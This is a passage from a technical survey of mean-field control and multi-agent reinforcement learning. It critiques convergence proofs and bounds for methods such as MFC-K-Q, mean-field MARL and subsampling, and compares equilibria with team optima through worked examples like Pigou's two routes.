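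Carmona and Laurière prove that, with high probability, the final error is at most a learning error plus terms proportional to the spacing of the grids of distributions and rules. More data reduces only the learning error. The proof requires smooth rewards and dynamics and a Lipschitz value function. The value function is Lipschitz if $\gamma L < 1$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the update. The theorem also covers value functions that are only Hölder continuous, like those in Motte and Pham's bound, but the grids then have to be much finer. With a Hölder exponent of 0.15, halving the spacing reduces the error it causes by only about 10 per cent.

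The learner must also visit every entry at least once in every window of $T$ steps. Picking the best-looking rule most of the time and a random one otherwise does not guarantee this. A learner that can start a simulator anywhere can cycle through the table, which makes $T$ the number of entries. The required number of updates grows at least as fast as $T^{4.3}$, even for the best choice of $\kappa$. For the fleet's 1,331 entries that is about $3 \times 10^{13}$ updates, before the factors for accuracy and discounting. MFC-K-Q needs 1,331 observations if it can also start anywhere and there is no common noise.

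An accurate Q-function may not identify the best rule when two rules have almost the same value, but the resulting loss of reward is small. If the Q-function is wrong by at most $e$, always choosing the rule with the highest estimated value loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted reward, or $20e$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

### A benchmark with a known answer

In the linear-quadratic model, states and actions are real numbers or vectors. An agent's next state is a linear function of its own state and action and of the population's averages of both, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. Suppose many drones hover along a line. A drone at $x$ that takes action $a$ moves to $x+a$ plus noise, and its cost per step is

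$$(x-\bar x)^2 + 4\bar x^2 + (a-\bar a)^2 + \bar a^2$$

where bars denote population averages. The drones should stay close together and keep their average near zero without moving too much.

Subtracting the average splits this into two independent problems, one for a drone's deviation $x-\bar x$ and one for $\bar x$ itself. Each is a textbook control problem for one agent. Carmona and Laurière prove that the optimal control is unique and, in this one-dimensional case, has the form

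$$a = -k\,(x-\bar x) - l\,\bar x$$

For the drones with $\gamma = 0.9$, $k$ is 0.588 and $l$ is 0.812. In each step, a drone closes 59 per cent of its distance to the group's average, and the average moves 81 per cent of the way to zero.

A learner that does not know the dynamics can find these two numbers by zeroth-order optimisation. It makes small random changes to the parameters, measures the total cost and moves in the direction that lowered it. The cost of the deviations is proportional to $(1+k^2)/(1-0.9(1-k)^2)$, which is 2.15 at $k = 0.25$ and 1.81 at $k = 0.35$, so the learner raises $k$. The slope is zero only at the optimum, so the search cannot get stuck elsewhere. Carmona and Laurière prove that a policy gradient method of this kind converges in the linear-quadratic model, including when the learner observes only the empirical distribution of a finite population.

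This benchmark is easier than most problems because the best $k$ and $l$ do not depend on the noise, so they are also optimal for a finite team that uses its own average. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a learning method works, but not to measure how much a team loses by using the policy from the mean-field limit.

### Why the gradient is hard to estimate

For a single agent, the REINFORCE algorithm estimates the gradient from trajectories alone by multiplying the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken. The unknown transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$. In mean-field control they do depend on $\theta$, because the policy determines the population distribution, which affects everyone's transitions and rewards.

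Suppose the fleet starts evenly split, each vehicle in B moves with probability $\theta$ in the first step, and no vehicle moves afterwards. For $\theta$ up to 0.4, the total reward is $8 + 4.45\,\theta$, so the planner should raise $\theta$. REINFORCE, applied to one vehicle while the fleet's path stays fixed, gives a slope of $-0.05$, which has the wrong sign because it reflects only the penalty for moving.

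*Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control* (Meunier, Pham and Reisinger, 2026) derives the full gradient for finitely many states, a finite horizon and no common noise. Besides the REINFORCE term, the gradient contains the derivatives of the rewards, the policy and the transition probabilities with respect to the distribution. The rewards and transition probabilities are unknown, and their derivatives cannot be observed in trajectories.

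Their remedy is to add random noise to the distribution itself. They describe $\mu_t$ by its logits $l_t = \log\mu_t$, add $\sigma\Lambda_t$, where $\Lambda_t$ is standard Gaussian noise, and convert the result back into a distribution. A simulated agent then acts, moves and earns rewards as if this noisy distribution were the real one. The noisy logits have a Gaussian density centred on $l_t$, and $\theta$ enters only through that centre and through the policy. The derivative therefore falls on a density the learner knows, instead of on the unknown rewards and transitions:

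$$\nabla_\theta V_\sigma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\Lambda_t \nabla_\theta l_t + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)\Big) G_t\Big]$$

Here $V_\sigma$ is the value with noise, and $G_t$ is the reward from step $t$ onwards. In effect, the learner nudges the distribution at random and checks which nudges precede high rewards. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, this gradient converges to the true one.

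The formula still contains $\nabla_\theta l_t$, the response of the distribution to the parameters. Meunier and colleagues estimate it with the same method, using a reward of 1 if the agent is in a given state at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate for each time step needs only the estimates for earlier steps. The response at time zero is zero because the starting distribution is fixed, so the algorithm can start there and work forward in time.

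Smaller noise reduces the bias of the gradient estimate but increases its variance. The bias is proportional to $\sigma$, with a constant that can grow exponentially with the horizon $T$ when transitions depend on the distribution. The worst term in the bound on the squared error grows like $\sigma^{-2T-4}$ as $\sigma$ shrinks. At $\sigma = 0.2$, this factor is about $10^7$ for three steps and $6 \times 10^{16}$ for ten. For this reason, Meunier and colleagues trained on three-step episodes in one test, then ran the policy for 50 steps. Their theorems bound the error of the estimated gradient but do not show that following it leads to the best policy.

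### Natural policy gradient for several classes

Mondal and colleagues propose a policy gradient method for $K$ classes of agents. It simulates one representative agent per class alongside the computed distribution, so the work per simulated step grows with $K$ instead of $N$. The method uses natural gradient steps, which account for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. It finds the direction of each step by least squares, as the vector $w$ for which $w \cdot \nabla\log\pi$ best predicts each action's advantage, meaning how much better that action is than the policy's average.

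Mondal and colleagues guarantee that order $\delta^{-3}$ samples bring the average value of the policies produced during training within $\delta + \sqrt{b}/(1-\gamma)$ of the best, where $b$ measures how poorly the policy's parameters can represent the advantages. Making $\delta$ smaller than the mean-field error brings little benefit, so they set $\delta$ equal to that error. Ignoring constants, the fleet of 4,900 cars and 100 trucks then needs about 244,000 samples if classes matter only as shares of the whole fleet, and about 670 if shares within each class matter. The second number is smaller only because the mean-field error, and therefore $\delta$, is larger in that case.

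The proof has a gap because it takes its convergence result from single-agent theory, where the next state depends only on the current state and the sampled action. In mean-field control, the next population distribution depends on the whole policy, and the representative agent's sampled action does not affect it. The advantage therefore measures what one agent gains by acting differently while the population's path stays the same.

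In the fleet, a vehicle in B always gains 0.1 by staying, so the update lowers the probability of moving until nobody moves, and the total reward falls from 9.78 to 8.0. A richer policy does not help, since the advantages are already exact. The guarantee is sound if agents do not affect one another, but a mean field is unnecessary in that case.

A planner can avoid the problem by drawing the whole rule $h$ at random and having everyone follow it. The sampled action is then $h$, which determines the next distribution, so the single-agent theory applies to the distribution-level problem. However, the planner has to explore $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ parameters at once.

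### What each method has to observe

| Method | What the learner needs | Common noise |
|---|---|---|
| MFC-K-Q | The next distribution and average reward for a given distribution and rule | No |
| Q-learning on a simplex | The same, with repeated visits to every entry | Yes |
| Zeroth-order search, linear-quadratic model | Total costs of runs, from the limit or from $N$ agents | Yes |
| Noisy-distribution gradient (Meunier and colleagues) | The limit's distribution path, and single agents that respond to any distribution the learner chooses | No |
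| Natural policy gradient (Mondal and colleagues) | The transition probabilities of the limit | No |

A simulator of the mean-field limit can start at any distribution and returns $\Phi(\mu,h)$ exactly, while a simulator of $N$ agents returns a random result. With 50 vehicles, the share in A typically differs from its expected value by about half a grid step, so one visit per grid point leaves a noticeable error.

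Even with repeated visits, MFC-K-Q approaches the value of the mean-field limit, not that of the finite team. It averages the next distributions and then looks up the value at that average, so it misses the loss from random deviations. Q-learning instead averages the values at the next distributions, so it can learn the true value for 50 vehicles. Carmona and Laurière point out that the possible distributions of a finite team form a natural grid. The fleet has 51 possible shares, which need no rounding, and a table with 121 rules has 6,171 entries. This is an ordinary finite decision process, so the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning applies.

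Data from a real fleet are harder to use. The company cannot restart its fleet at a chosen distribution, and it loses money on every bad rule it tries. If one step takes ten minutes, the 211,000 steps in the bound for MFC-K-Q would take four years of random driving. The method of Meunier and colleagues does not need formulas for the dynamics, but its simulated agents have to respond to distributions that differ from the actual one, which real vehicles cannot do. Zeroth-order search needs the least information, only the total cost of each trial, but the whole team has to carry out every trial.

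### Replacing the table with a neural network

For problems with many states, Carmona and Laurière adapt the deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm. One neural network, the critic, estimates $Q(\mu,h)$. Another, the actor, takes a distribution and outputs a rule, and training shifts that rule in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. With ten states and five actions, nine numbers describe the distribution and 40 describe the rule, and the algorithm uses no grid. Carmona and Laurière note that convergence guarantees for deep reinforcement learning in this setting are still an open research topic.

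The convergence proof for MFC-K-Q depends on the kernel average. If the stored values are wrong by at most 1, a weighted average of them is also wrong by at most 1, and the factor $\gamma$ then shrinks the error. A neural network fitted to these values can be wrong by more than 1 between the data points. If fitting multiplies the error by more than $1/\gamma$ (about 1.11 at $\gamma = 0.9$), the error can grow with each round.

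The theorem that links the limit to a team of $N$ agents applies however the planner found the policy. If a network's policy is within $\delta$ of the limit's optimum, it is within $\delta$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the best smooth shared policy for the team. But the network must be smooth enough for the theorem to apply. At $\gamma = 0.9$, moving everyone from one state to another must not change the probability of any action by more than 0.11, even if agents' transitions do not depend on the population.

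The error bounds of Meunier and colleagues apply to neural networks if the action probabilities have bounded second derivatives with respect to the logits. This excludes networks with sharp corners, such as ReLU networks. The natural policy gradient assumes that every change in the parameters changes the action probabilities by a minimum amount. An ordinary softmax output layer violates this, because adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

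The linear-quadratic guarantee covers only linear policies, but the model is still useful for checking a neural network because the learned policy can be compared with the exact solution. In other problems, simulating a trained policy with the real number of agents shows how much reward it gets. That reward is a lower bound on the best the team could do, but none of these methods gives a matching upper bound for a neural network.

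## Learning from a sample of agents or from an average action

The algorithms so far learn values for whole distributions. A finite team can also keep a Q-function for each agent and shrink each function's input, either by replacing the other agents' actions with their average or by including only a few of the other agents.

### The average action

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, average the actions. Their starting point is agent $j$'s Q-function $Q^j(s,\mathbf{a})$, which depends on the state $s$ of the whole system and on everyone's actions $\mathbf{a}$. They assume that it is an average of pairwise terms, one for each of the $N^j$ neighbours that affect agent $j$ directly. With the neighbours numbered from 1 to $N^j$, this means

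$$Q^j(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{Q^j(s,a^j,a^1) + Q^j(s,a^j,a^2) + \dots + Q^j(s,a^j,a^{N^j})}{N^j}$$

They write each action as a vector with a 1 in the position of the chosen action and 0 elsewhere. The average of the neighbours' vectors, $\bar a^j$, then lists the share of neighbours that chose each action. Neighbour $k$'s action is this average plus a deviation $\delta^{k}$, and a Taylor expansion around the average gives

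$$Q^j(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j) + \nabla Q^j \cdot \frac{1}{N^j}\sum_k \delta^{k} + \frac{1}{2N^j}\sum_k \delta^{k}\cdot\nabla^2 Q^j\,\delta^{k}$$

Deviations from the average action sum to zero, so the first-order term of the Taylor expansion vanishes. Dropping the second-order term leaves $Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j)$. If each of 50 vehicles either moves or stays, the number of others that move ranges from 0 to 49, so each vehicle needs 100 entries per state instead of $2^{50}$. Later methods, such as the one in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keep the pairwise decomposition.

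Yang and colleagues bound each neighbour's second-order term and argue that these terms tend to cancel. The bound does not depend on the number of neighbours, so it does not show that the error shrinks in a larger team. The Taylor step need not cause any error, however. Each neighbour's actual action is a corner point of the space of average actions, so the pairwise function can be chosen to be linear between the corners, which makes the second-order term zero.

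The pairwise assumption is the restrictive step because it makes the Q-function linear in the neighbours' action shares. In the fleet that starts evenly split, the total reward rises with the share of vehicles in B that leave, up to 40 per cent, and then falls. A sum of pairwise terms cannot reproduce this peak, but a neural network that takes $\bar a^j$ as an input can, so the practical algorithm is more flexible than its derivation suggests.

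The average action also leaves out which agents took which actions. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that, unlike the mean field in games and control, it contains no distribution of states. Suppose 25 of the 50 vehicles are in each zone and ten vehicles move. The average action is the same whether all ten leave A or all ten leave B, but the outcomes differ. If they leave B, the share in A rises to 0.7 and the best achievable total is 9.78. If they leave A, the share falls to 0.3 and the best total is 9.38. The state $s$ still covers every vehicle, so in theory the table also keeps growing exponentially with the size of the team.

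### How the agents learn

After each step, agent $j$ moves one entry part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j) + \eta\,\big(r^j + \gamma v^j(s')\big)$$

Here $v^j(s')$ is the expected Q-value in the next state under the agents' current policies. The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q^j(s,a,\bar a^j)/T)$. It acts almost at random when the temperature $T$ is high, and almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value when $T$ is low.

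Each agent's choice depends on its neighbours' average action, which in turn depends on that agent's choice. Yang and colleagues avoid this circularity by having agents respond to the average from the previous step. *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) notes that this can delay agents' reactions to one another. If drivers prefer the emptier of two roads and all respond to the last step's traffic, they can all switch roads at every step.

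Yang and colleagues illustrate the update with nine agents on a three-by-three grid whose opposite edges join. Each agent chooses up or down and earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 when zero, one, two, three or four of its neighbours make the same choice. The reward is linear in the share of matching neighbours, so the pairwise form is exact here. When an agent and its four neighbours all play down, the agent earns 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises its entry for that case from 0.82 to 0.938, and the entry approaches 2 if everyone keeps playing down.

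### What the convergence proof needs

Yang and colleagues prove that the learned values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. Their main condition comes from Nash Q-learning, an older method in which the current Q-values define a one-shot game in each state and the agents update towards an equilibrium of that game. In every one-shot game that comes up during training, the equilibrium must be either the best outcome for every agent at once or a saddle point, where no agent gains by changing its own action or loses when the others change theirs.

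Few games satisfy this condition throughout training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when a one-shot game has several equilibria, agents may update towards different ones, and learning can diverge. A team with a shared reward always has an outcome that is best for everyone, but agents that respond to an average may not find it. If the reward on the grid when everyone plays up were half the reward when everyone plays down, an agent whose neighbours all play up would still lose by switching alone. Yang and colleagues report that in practice their algorithm converged even when the condition did not hold.

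The proof also relies on conflicting conditions on the temperature. The agents' responses must settle on a single average action, which Yang and colleagues show for $T > K/2$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the Q-function with respect to actions. But another assumption requires $T$ to fall to zero. Both can hold only if $K = 0$, in which case the agents have no reason to take each other's actions into account.

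In the grid game, the Q-values change by 4 as the share of neighbours playing up goes from 0 to 1, so the threshold is $T = 2$. Above this threshold, a population in which everyone responds to the same average settles at half up and half down. At $T = 1$, it settles at about 98 per cent up or 98 per cent down, depending on where it started.

Even when the algorithm does converge, the result is an equilibrium and not necessarily the planner's optimum.

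### A table for a small team

*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) keeps the states as well as the actions, but only for $k$ of the $n$ local agents. Its model has one global agent, with state $s_g$ and action $a_g$, and $n$ identical local agents, where agent $i$ has state $s_i$ and action $a_i$. The team's reward is $r_g(s_g,a_g)$ plus the average of $r_l(s_i,s_g,a_i)$ over the local agents.

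The global agent's next state depends on $s_g$ and $a_g$, and a local agent's next state depends on $s_i$, $s_g$ and $a_i$.

No local agent's state or action appears in another's transitions or reward. Local agents affect one another only through the global agent, whose action can depend on all their states. This rules out congestion and infection between neighbours. It also rules out the two-zone fleet, whose reward depends on how far the share in A is from 0.7 and is not an average of separate terms. The same problem arises in one of the paper's motivating examples, where traffic controllers each send some vehicles onto a main road and the reward is a bell-shaped function of the total.

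A charging truck that serves 1,000 vehicles fits the model. The truck parks in zone A or zone B. A vehicle earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the truck's zone and loses 0.1 whenever it moves.

The algorithm, SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, learns as if the team had only $k$ local agents. It stores a value for each possible set of counts of those agents over their state-action pairs and repeatedly applies the Bellman update, drawing next states from a simulator. For each state and action of the truck, there are 176,851 such sets for a sample of 100 vehicles and about 168 million for all 1,000.

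At each step when the system runs, the truck draws 100 vehicles at random, looks up the best joint action for a team arranged like that sample, and carries out its own part of that action. Each vehicle draws 99 others and does the same. An earlier algorithm, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making* (2024), used sampling only for the global agent's decision.

The paper's theorem gives a loss of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, up to logarithmic factors, that does not grow with $n$. As in an opinion poll, accuracy depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size.

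A larger sample lowers the loss but enlarges the table. With two states and two actions, halving $1/\sqrt{k}$ takes four times as many sampled agents and a table about 64 times as large. With ten states and five actions, there are about 3.2 million possible sets of counts for a sample of five agents and about $7 \times 10^{39}$ for a sample of 100. As with the grid over distributions, the number of state-action pairs appears in the exponent of the table size.

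Anand, Karmarkar and Qu suggest letting the sample size $k$ grow like $\log n$, which makes the learning time polylogarithmic in $n$. For 1,000 agents, $k$ is about seven. The loss then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so halving it would mean going from 1,000 agents to $10^{12}$.

### The bound in numbers

The theorem says that, with high probability, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

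$$\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{(n-k+1)\,\ell}{2nk}} + \frac{4}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{40\,R\,xyz\,k^{y+1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible size of the reward, and $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the numbers of local states, local actions and global actions. For $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 100$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $R = 1$ and $x = y = z = 2$, the logarithm $\ell$ is 21.9, the first term is 31.4 and the second is 0.4, so the bound is about 32. With rewards between −1 and 1, every discounted total lies between −10 and 10, so no policy can be more than 20 worse than another. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for this team, although the theorem still gives a rate. In a very large population, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would take samples of about 210,000 agents.

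The actual loss can be far smaller. Suppose the vehicles stay parked and only the truck decides where to go. Sampling 100 of the 1,000 vehicles then lowers the total reward by at most about 0.15, because the truck is likely to pick the wrong zone only when the vehicles are split almost evenly, and then the choice has little effect on the reward.

The learning stage also has a large constant. In this example, if the global agent has two states, a lemma used by the theorem requires about $4 \times 10^{22}$ simulated transitions for each update of an entry.

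### When agents draw different samples

The vehicles have to act on a shared plan, but separate samples can lead them to different plans. Suppose 10,000 vehicles are evenly split between the zones, and the truck starts at a depot, drives to A or B in the first step and stays there. The best plan is to send the truck to one zone and immediately move the other zone's vehicles there, for a total of 8.95.

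A sampled team does best by gathering wherever most of its vehicles already are, since that takes the fewest moves. But the fleet is evenly split, so samples with an odd number of vehicles have a majority in A about as often as in B. About half of the vehicles therefore end up in each zone, and the truck meets only half of them. The rest move one step later, and the total is about 8.46.

Larger samples do not fix this. Even if each vehicle samples all the others except one, which vehicle is left out determines which zone appears to have the majority. The loss is still about 0.5 at $k = 9{,}999$, where the printed bound is about 0.1, so the theorem cannot hold as stated for agents that sample separately. If all the agents use the same random sample, they agree on a zone and the problem disappears. The paper's appendix includes variants with shared randomness.

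The algorithm reduces the work of learning, but it doesn't reduce communication when each agent draws its own sample. If 1,000 vehicles each observe 99 others, they make 99,000 observations per step, while counting the whole fleet takes 1,000 reports and one broadcast.

### Learning in turns under limited communication

Anand and Karmarkar (2026) do limit communication in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*. The global agent sees its own state and those of $k$ local agents, and each local agent sees only its own state and the global agent's. The truck would receive 100 reports and send one broadcast per step.

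ALTERNATING-MARL improves the two policies in turn. While the vehicles' shared policy is fixed, the truck learns its best response on a simulated team of $k$ vehicles. The table no longer needs to include the vehicles' actions, so for 100 vehicles it has 101 rows for each state and action of the truck instead of 176,851. Then the truck's policy is fixed, and the vehicles learn. The truck's action depends on 100 vehicles, so a single vehicle cannot predict it. The algorithm therefore simulates 100 copies of the vehicle, which act one after another within each step.

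The algorithm accepts a new policy only if it raises the estimated total reward by more than a tolerance. The total cannot rise forever, so the process eventually stops. Anand and Karmarkar prove that it stops at an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. Neither the truck nor the vehicles as a group can then gain much by changing policy while the other keeps its own.

The truck and the vehicles may still gain a lot by changing their policies together. Suppose meeting in A pays 0.5 per step and meeting in B pays 1. If the truck always parks in A and the vehicles always go to A, neither side benefits from going to B alone. Starting from A, they earn a total of 5, but could earn 9.4 by moving to B together. Anand and Karmarkar say they must settle for an equilibrium because agents with limited observation cannot carry out a policy that needs everyone's state. But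 some pair of policies is still the best that the agents can carry out, and improving the two policies in turn may not find it.

A practical version of the algorithm needs a much smaller tolerance than the printed one. For $k = 100$, $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, and two local states and two global actions, the printed tolerance is about 259. No total discounted reward can exceed 10, so the algorithm rejects every improvement and returns the random policies it started with. The tolerance stays above 10 until $k$ reaches about 78,000.

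### Sampling by strength of connection

Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow agents to affect one another's transitions directly. As in graphon control, agent $i$ responds to the other agents' states weighted by the link strengths $W$, but here the weights are scaled to add up to 1:

$$\bar w_{ij} = \frac{W(\alpha_i,\alpha_j)}{\sum_{m \ne i} W(\alpha_i,\alpha_m)}$$

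In their algorithm, GMFS, each agent draws $\kappa$ others with these weights as probabilities and takes the plain average of their states. In the example of two towns with link strength 0.8 within a town and 0.2 between them, about eight of every ten draws come from the agent's own town. Drawing uniformly would give about five from each town and misrepresent the agent's surroundings.

The bound on the loss is again of order $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$. For two states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\kappa = 100$ and the smallest Lipschitz constant that the theorem allows, the bound is about 74. The learning stage needs about $5 \times 10^{10}$ simulated transitions per update, far fewer than the lemma for SUBSAMPLE-MFQ requires. Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues have no matching lower bound, so whether a better rate is possible remains open.

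The more serious problem is that the Q-function measures the sampled team's reward in SUBSAMPLE-MFQ but only one agent's own reward in GMFS. The Bellman update in GMFS takes the maximum over the neighbours' actions as well as the agent's. The agent then carries out its part of the maximizing joint action, but nothing makes the neighbours carry out theirs.

The two-zone fleet, with all links equally strong, fits this model. A vehicle in B does best if it stays while 40 per cent of the other vehicles there leave, because it then gets the better distribution without the penalty for moving. Every vehicle reasons this way, so none moves. From an even split, a large fleet earns 8.0 instead of 9.78, however many neighbours each vehicle samples. The paper defines its optimal policy as the one that acts greedily on this Q-function, so the theorem can limit the loss from sampling but not the distance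 from the team optimum.

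## Equilibrium and team optimum

A model of drivers choosing between two routes shows how far an equilibrium can be from the team optimum, and it can be solved in a few lines.

### Two routes

Every morning, many drivers travel between two towns by one of two routes. The first takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers who use it, and the second always takes one hour. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed a similar pair of roads in 1920.

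One driver has no noticeable effect on $x$. Whenever $x$ is below 1, the first route is faster, so any driver on the second gains by switching. At equilibrium all drivers take the first route, and the average trip lasts one hour.

If a planner sends a share $x$ of the drivers along the first route, the average trip takes

$$x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1$$

hours. This is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4. Nobody's trip is longer than at the equilibrium, and half of the drivers save 30 minutes. The plan is not an equilibrium, though, because a driver on the second route could also save 30 minutes by switching.

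The drivers ignore the delay they cause others. If a small extra share $\varepsilon$ joins the first route, each of the drivers already there, a share $x$ of the total, is delayed by $\varepsilon$ hours. The delay to these drivers totals $x\varepsilon$, or $x$ per newcomer. Adding this to the newcomer's own travel time gives the first route an adjusted travel time of $2x$, while the second route's is still 1. Drivers who respond to the adjusted times are indifferent at $x = 1/2$, so the equilibrium of the adjusted game is the team optimum. Human drivers would need a toll to respond this way, but a designer can change learning agents' reward signal during training without charging anyone.

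### The marginal effect in general

Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of agents in state $s$ that take action $a$, and let $R(\nu) = \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a,\nu)$ be the team's average reward. Its derivative with respect to one of the shares is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \nu(s,a)} = r(s,a,\nu) + \sum_{s',a'} \nu(s',a')\, \frac{\partial r(s',a',\nu)}{\partial \nu(s,a)}$$

The first term is the agent's own reward, and the sum is its marginal effect on the other agents' rewards. The shares add up to 1, so only the differences between these derivatives matter. If each agent receives the whole derivative as its reward and the agents do not affect one another's transitions, the team optimum is an equilibrium of the game.

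If they do, an agent also changes where the others go next, and its adjusted reward needs a further term:

$$\gamma \sum_{s',a'} \nu(s',a') \sum_{s''} \frac{\partial p(s''|s',a',\nu)}{\partial \nu(s,a)}\, U(s'')$$

Here $U(s'')$ is the rise in the team's future discounted reward per unit of population added to state $s''$. *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the continuous-time version. The planner's equation for the value function is the game's equation plus an integral, over the population, of the Hamiltonian's derivative with respect to the distribution. The Hamiltonian combines an agent's running cost with the effect of its movement on future costs.

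A traffic model in Guo and Laurière (2026), *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, shows why the term with $U$ matters. A driver's state is the current road link and the time left on it, and the reward is typically a fixed penalty per step until arrival. Congestion lengthens the waiting times, so it affects the transitions but not the rewards, and a correction based only on the rewards would be zero.

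Many cooperative learning methods give every agent the team's average reward. In a finite team, this applies the marginal-effect correction automatically. Suppose 100 drivers all take the first route and one switches. The total travel time falls from 100 hours to 99.01, so the average falls by 0.0099 hours. A driver who wants to lower the average will therefore switch, and others will follow until about half remain. But one agent's effect on the average shrinks like $1/N$. In the mean-field limit it disappears, so every policy is an equilibrium. The marginal-effect correction is essentially this effect multiplied by $N$.

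### Potential games

Guo and Laurière define a potential mean-field game as one whose transitions do not depend on the population and whose population-dependent reward term is the derivative of a single function of $\nu$, the potential. In their example, each agent loses $\lambda\nu(s,a)$ when it shares a state-action pair with others, and the potential is $-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum \nu(s,a)^2$. The planner's total for the same congestion is twice as large, $-\lambda\sum \nu(s,a)^2$, so the equilibrium solves a planning problem that gives congestion half its true weight. In the two-route example, the equilibrium minimises $x^2/2 + (1-x)$, which keeps falling until $x = 1$, while the planner minimises $x^2 + (1-x)$.

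With the correction, a cooperative problem becomes a potential game whenever the transitions do not depend on the population, because the adjusted reward is the derivative of $R$. The potential is then the team's own reward. Every equilibrium of the adjusted game is a stationary point of that reward, but it is sure to be the global optimum only if $R$ is concave. Policies can produce exactly those sequences of state-action shares that satisfy a set of linear equations, which make each step's flow out of the states match the next step's shares. A mixture of two achievable sequences is therefore achievable too. If $\hat\nu$ is an equilibrium of the adjusted game and $\nu$ is any other achievable sequence, then

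$$R(\nu) \le R(\hat\nu) + \nabla R(\hat\nu) \cdot (\nu - \hat\nu) \le R(\hat\nu)$$

where $R$ now stands for the total over all steps. The first inequality is concavity. The second holds because no agent can gain by deviating at the adjusted rewards.

The two-zone fleet's reward is concave but has a corner at the optimum, where the share of vehicles in A is 0.7. Just below that share, the derivative gives each vehicle in A a bonus of 1 per step, so every vehicle in B would move, expecting to gain 9 at a cost of 0.1. Just above it, the bonus becomes a penalty of 1. At exactly 0.7, any bonus between −1 and 1 counts as a derivative, and the one that holds the fleet there is 1/90 per step, because its discounted total, $9 \times 1/90 = 0.1$, equals the cost of moving. An algorithm that uses the derivative from either side will overshoot.

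Meynard (2026), in *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games*, studies agents that steer through continuous space. Under fairly general conditions, gradient descent on the planner's cost converges to an equilibrium of the associated potential game, but this equilibrium may not be the planner's optimum. If the planner's cost is convex in the agents' controls, the equilibrium is unique and optimal. In this case, fictitious play, in which agents repeatedly respond to averages of past play, also converges to it.

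Without concavity, the correction may achieve nothing. Suppose each drone in a large swarm uses an old or a new radio link. A drone on the new link earns the share $x$ of drones that use it, and a drone on the old link earns half the share that uses the old one. The average reward is $\frac{1}{2}(1-x)^2 + x^2$. Adding the marginal effects doubles both rewards, so the equilibria stay the same. If all drones use the old link, none gains by switching alone, and the average is 0.5, although it would be 1 if all used the new link. Another equilibrium has a third of the drones on the new link, and its average, 1/3, is the lowest possible. To leave the old link for good, more than a third of the swarm must switch at the same time. Gradient ascent on the planner's objective also converges to the old link if $x$ starts below one third.

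### How much worse an equilibrium can be

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the equilibrium cost to the optimal cost, using the worst equilibrium if there are several. For the two routes it is 4/3. If the first route takes $x^{10}$ hours, the equilibrium cost is still 1 but the optimal cost is 0.285, so the ratio is 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases.

With linear costs, the worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 4/3, and this bound carries over to dynamic mean-field games with local congestion. Suppose an agent in state-action pair $(s,a)$ incurs a cost $b(s,a) + \lambda(s,a)\nu(s,a)$, where $b$ and $\lambda$ are non-negative, and transitions do not depend on the population. Let $\hat\nu$ be the equilibrium and $\nu^*$ the optimum, with total costs $\hat C$ and $C^*$. With the cost of each pair fixed at its equilibrium value, the optimal plan costs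 at least $\hat C$, since no agent can do better than its equilibrium policy. Replacing these with the costs under $\nu^*$ lowers the plan's total by $\lambda(\hat\nu - \nu^*)\nu^*$ in each pair, which is at most $\lambda\hat\nu^2/4$. These reductions sum to at most $\hat C/4$, so $\hat C \le C^* + \hat C/4$, and therefore $\hat C \le \frac{4}{3}C^*$.

The bound fails when agents impose costs on others who are in different states. *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. In each step an agent tries to stay or move, and with probability 0.01 it ends up in the state it did not intend. Its cost is five times the share of the population in state 0, plus 1 if the agent itself is in state 1. An agent's cost is lower in state 0 whatever the others do, so at equilibrium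 99 per cent of the agents are there and the average cost per step is 4.96. The planner keeps 99 per cent in state 1, at an average cost of 1.04. If the weight of 5 becomes $c$ and the failure probability goes to zero, the ratio of the equilibrium cost to the planner's cost approaches $c$, so no bound holds for all such games. The correction adds 5 to the cost of each agent in state 0 for its effect on the others, which outweighs the 1 it saves by being there.

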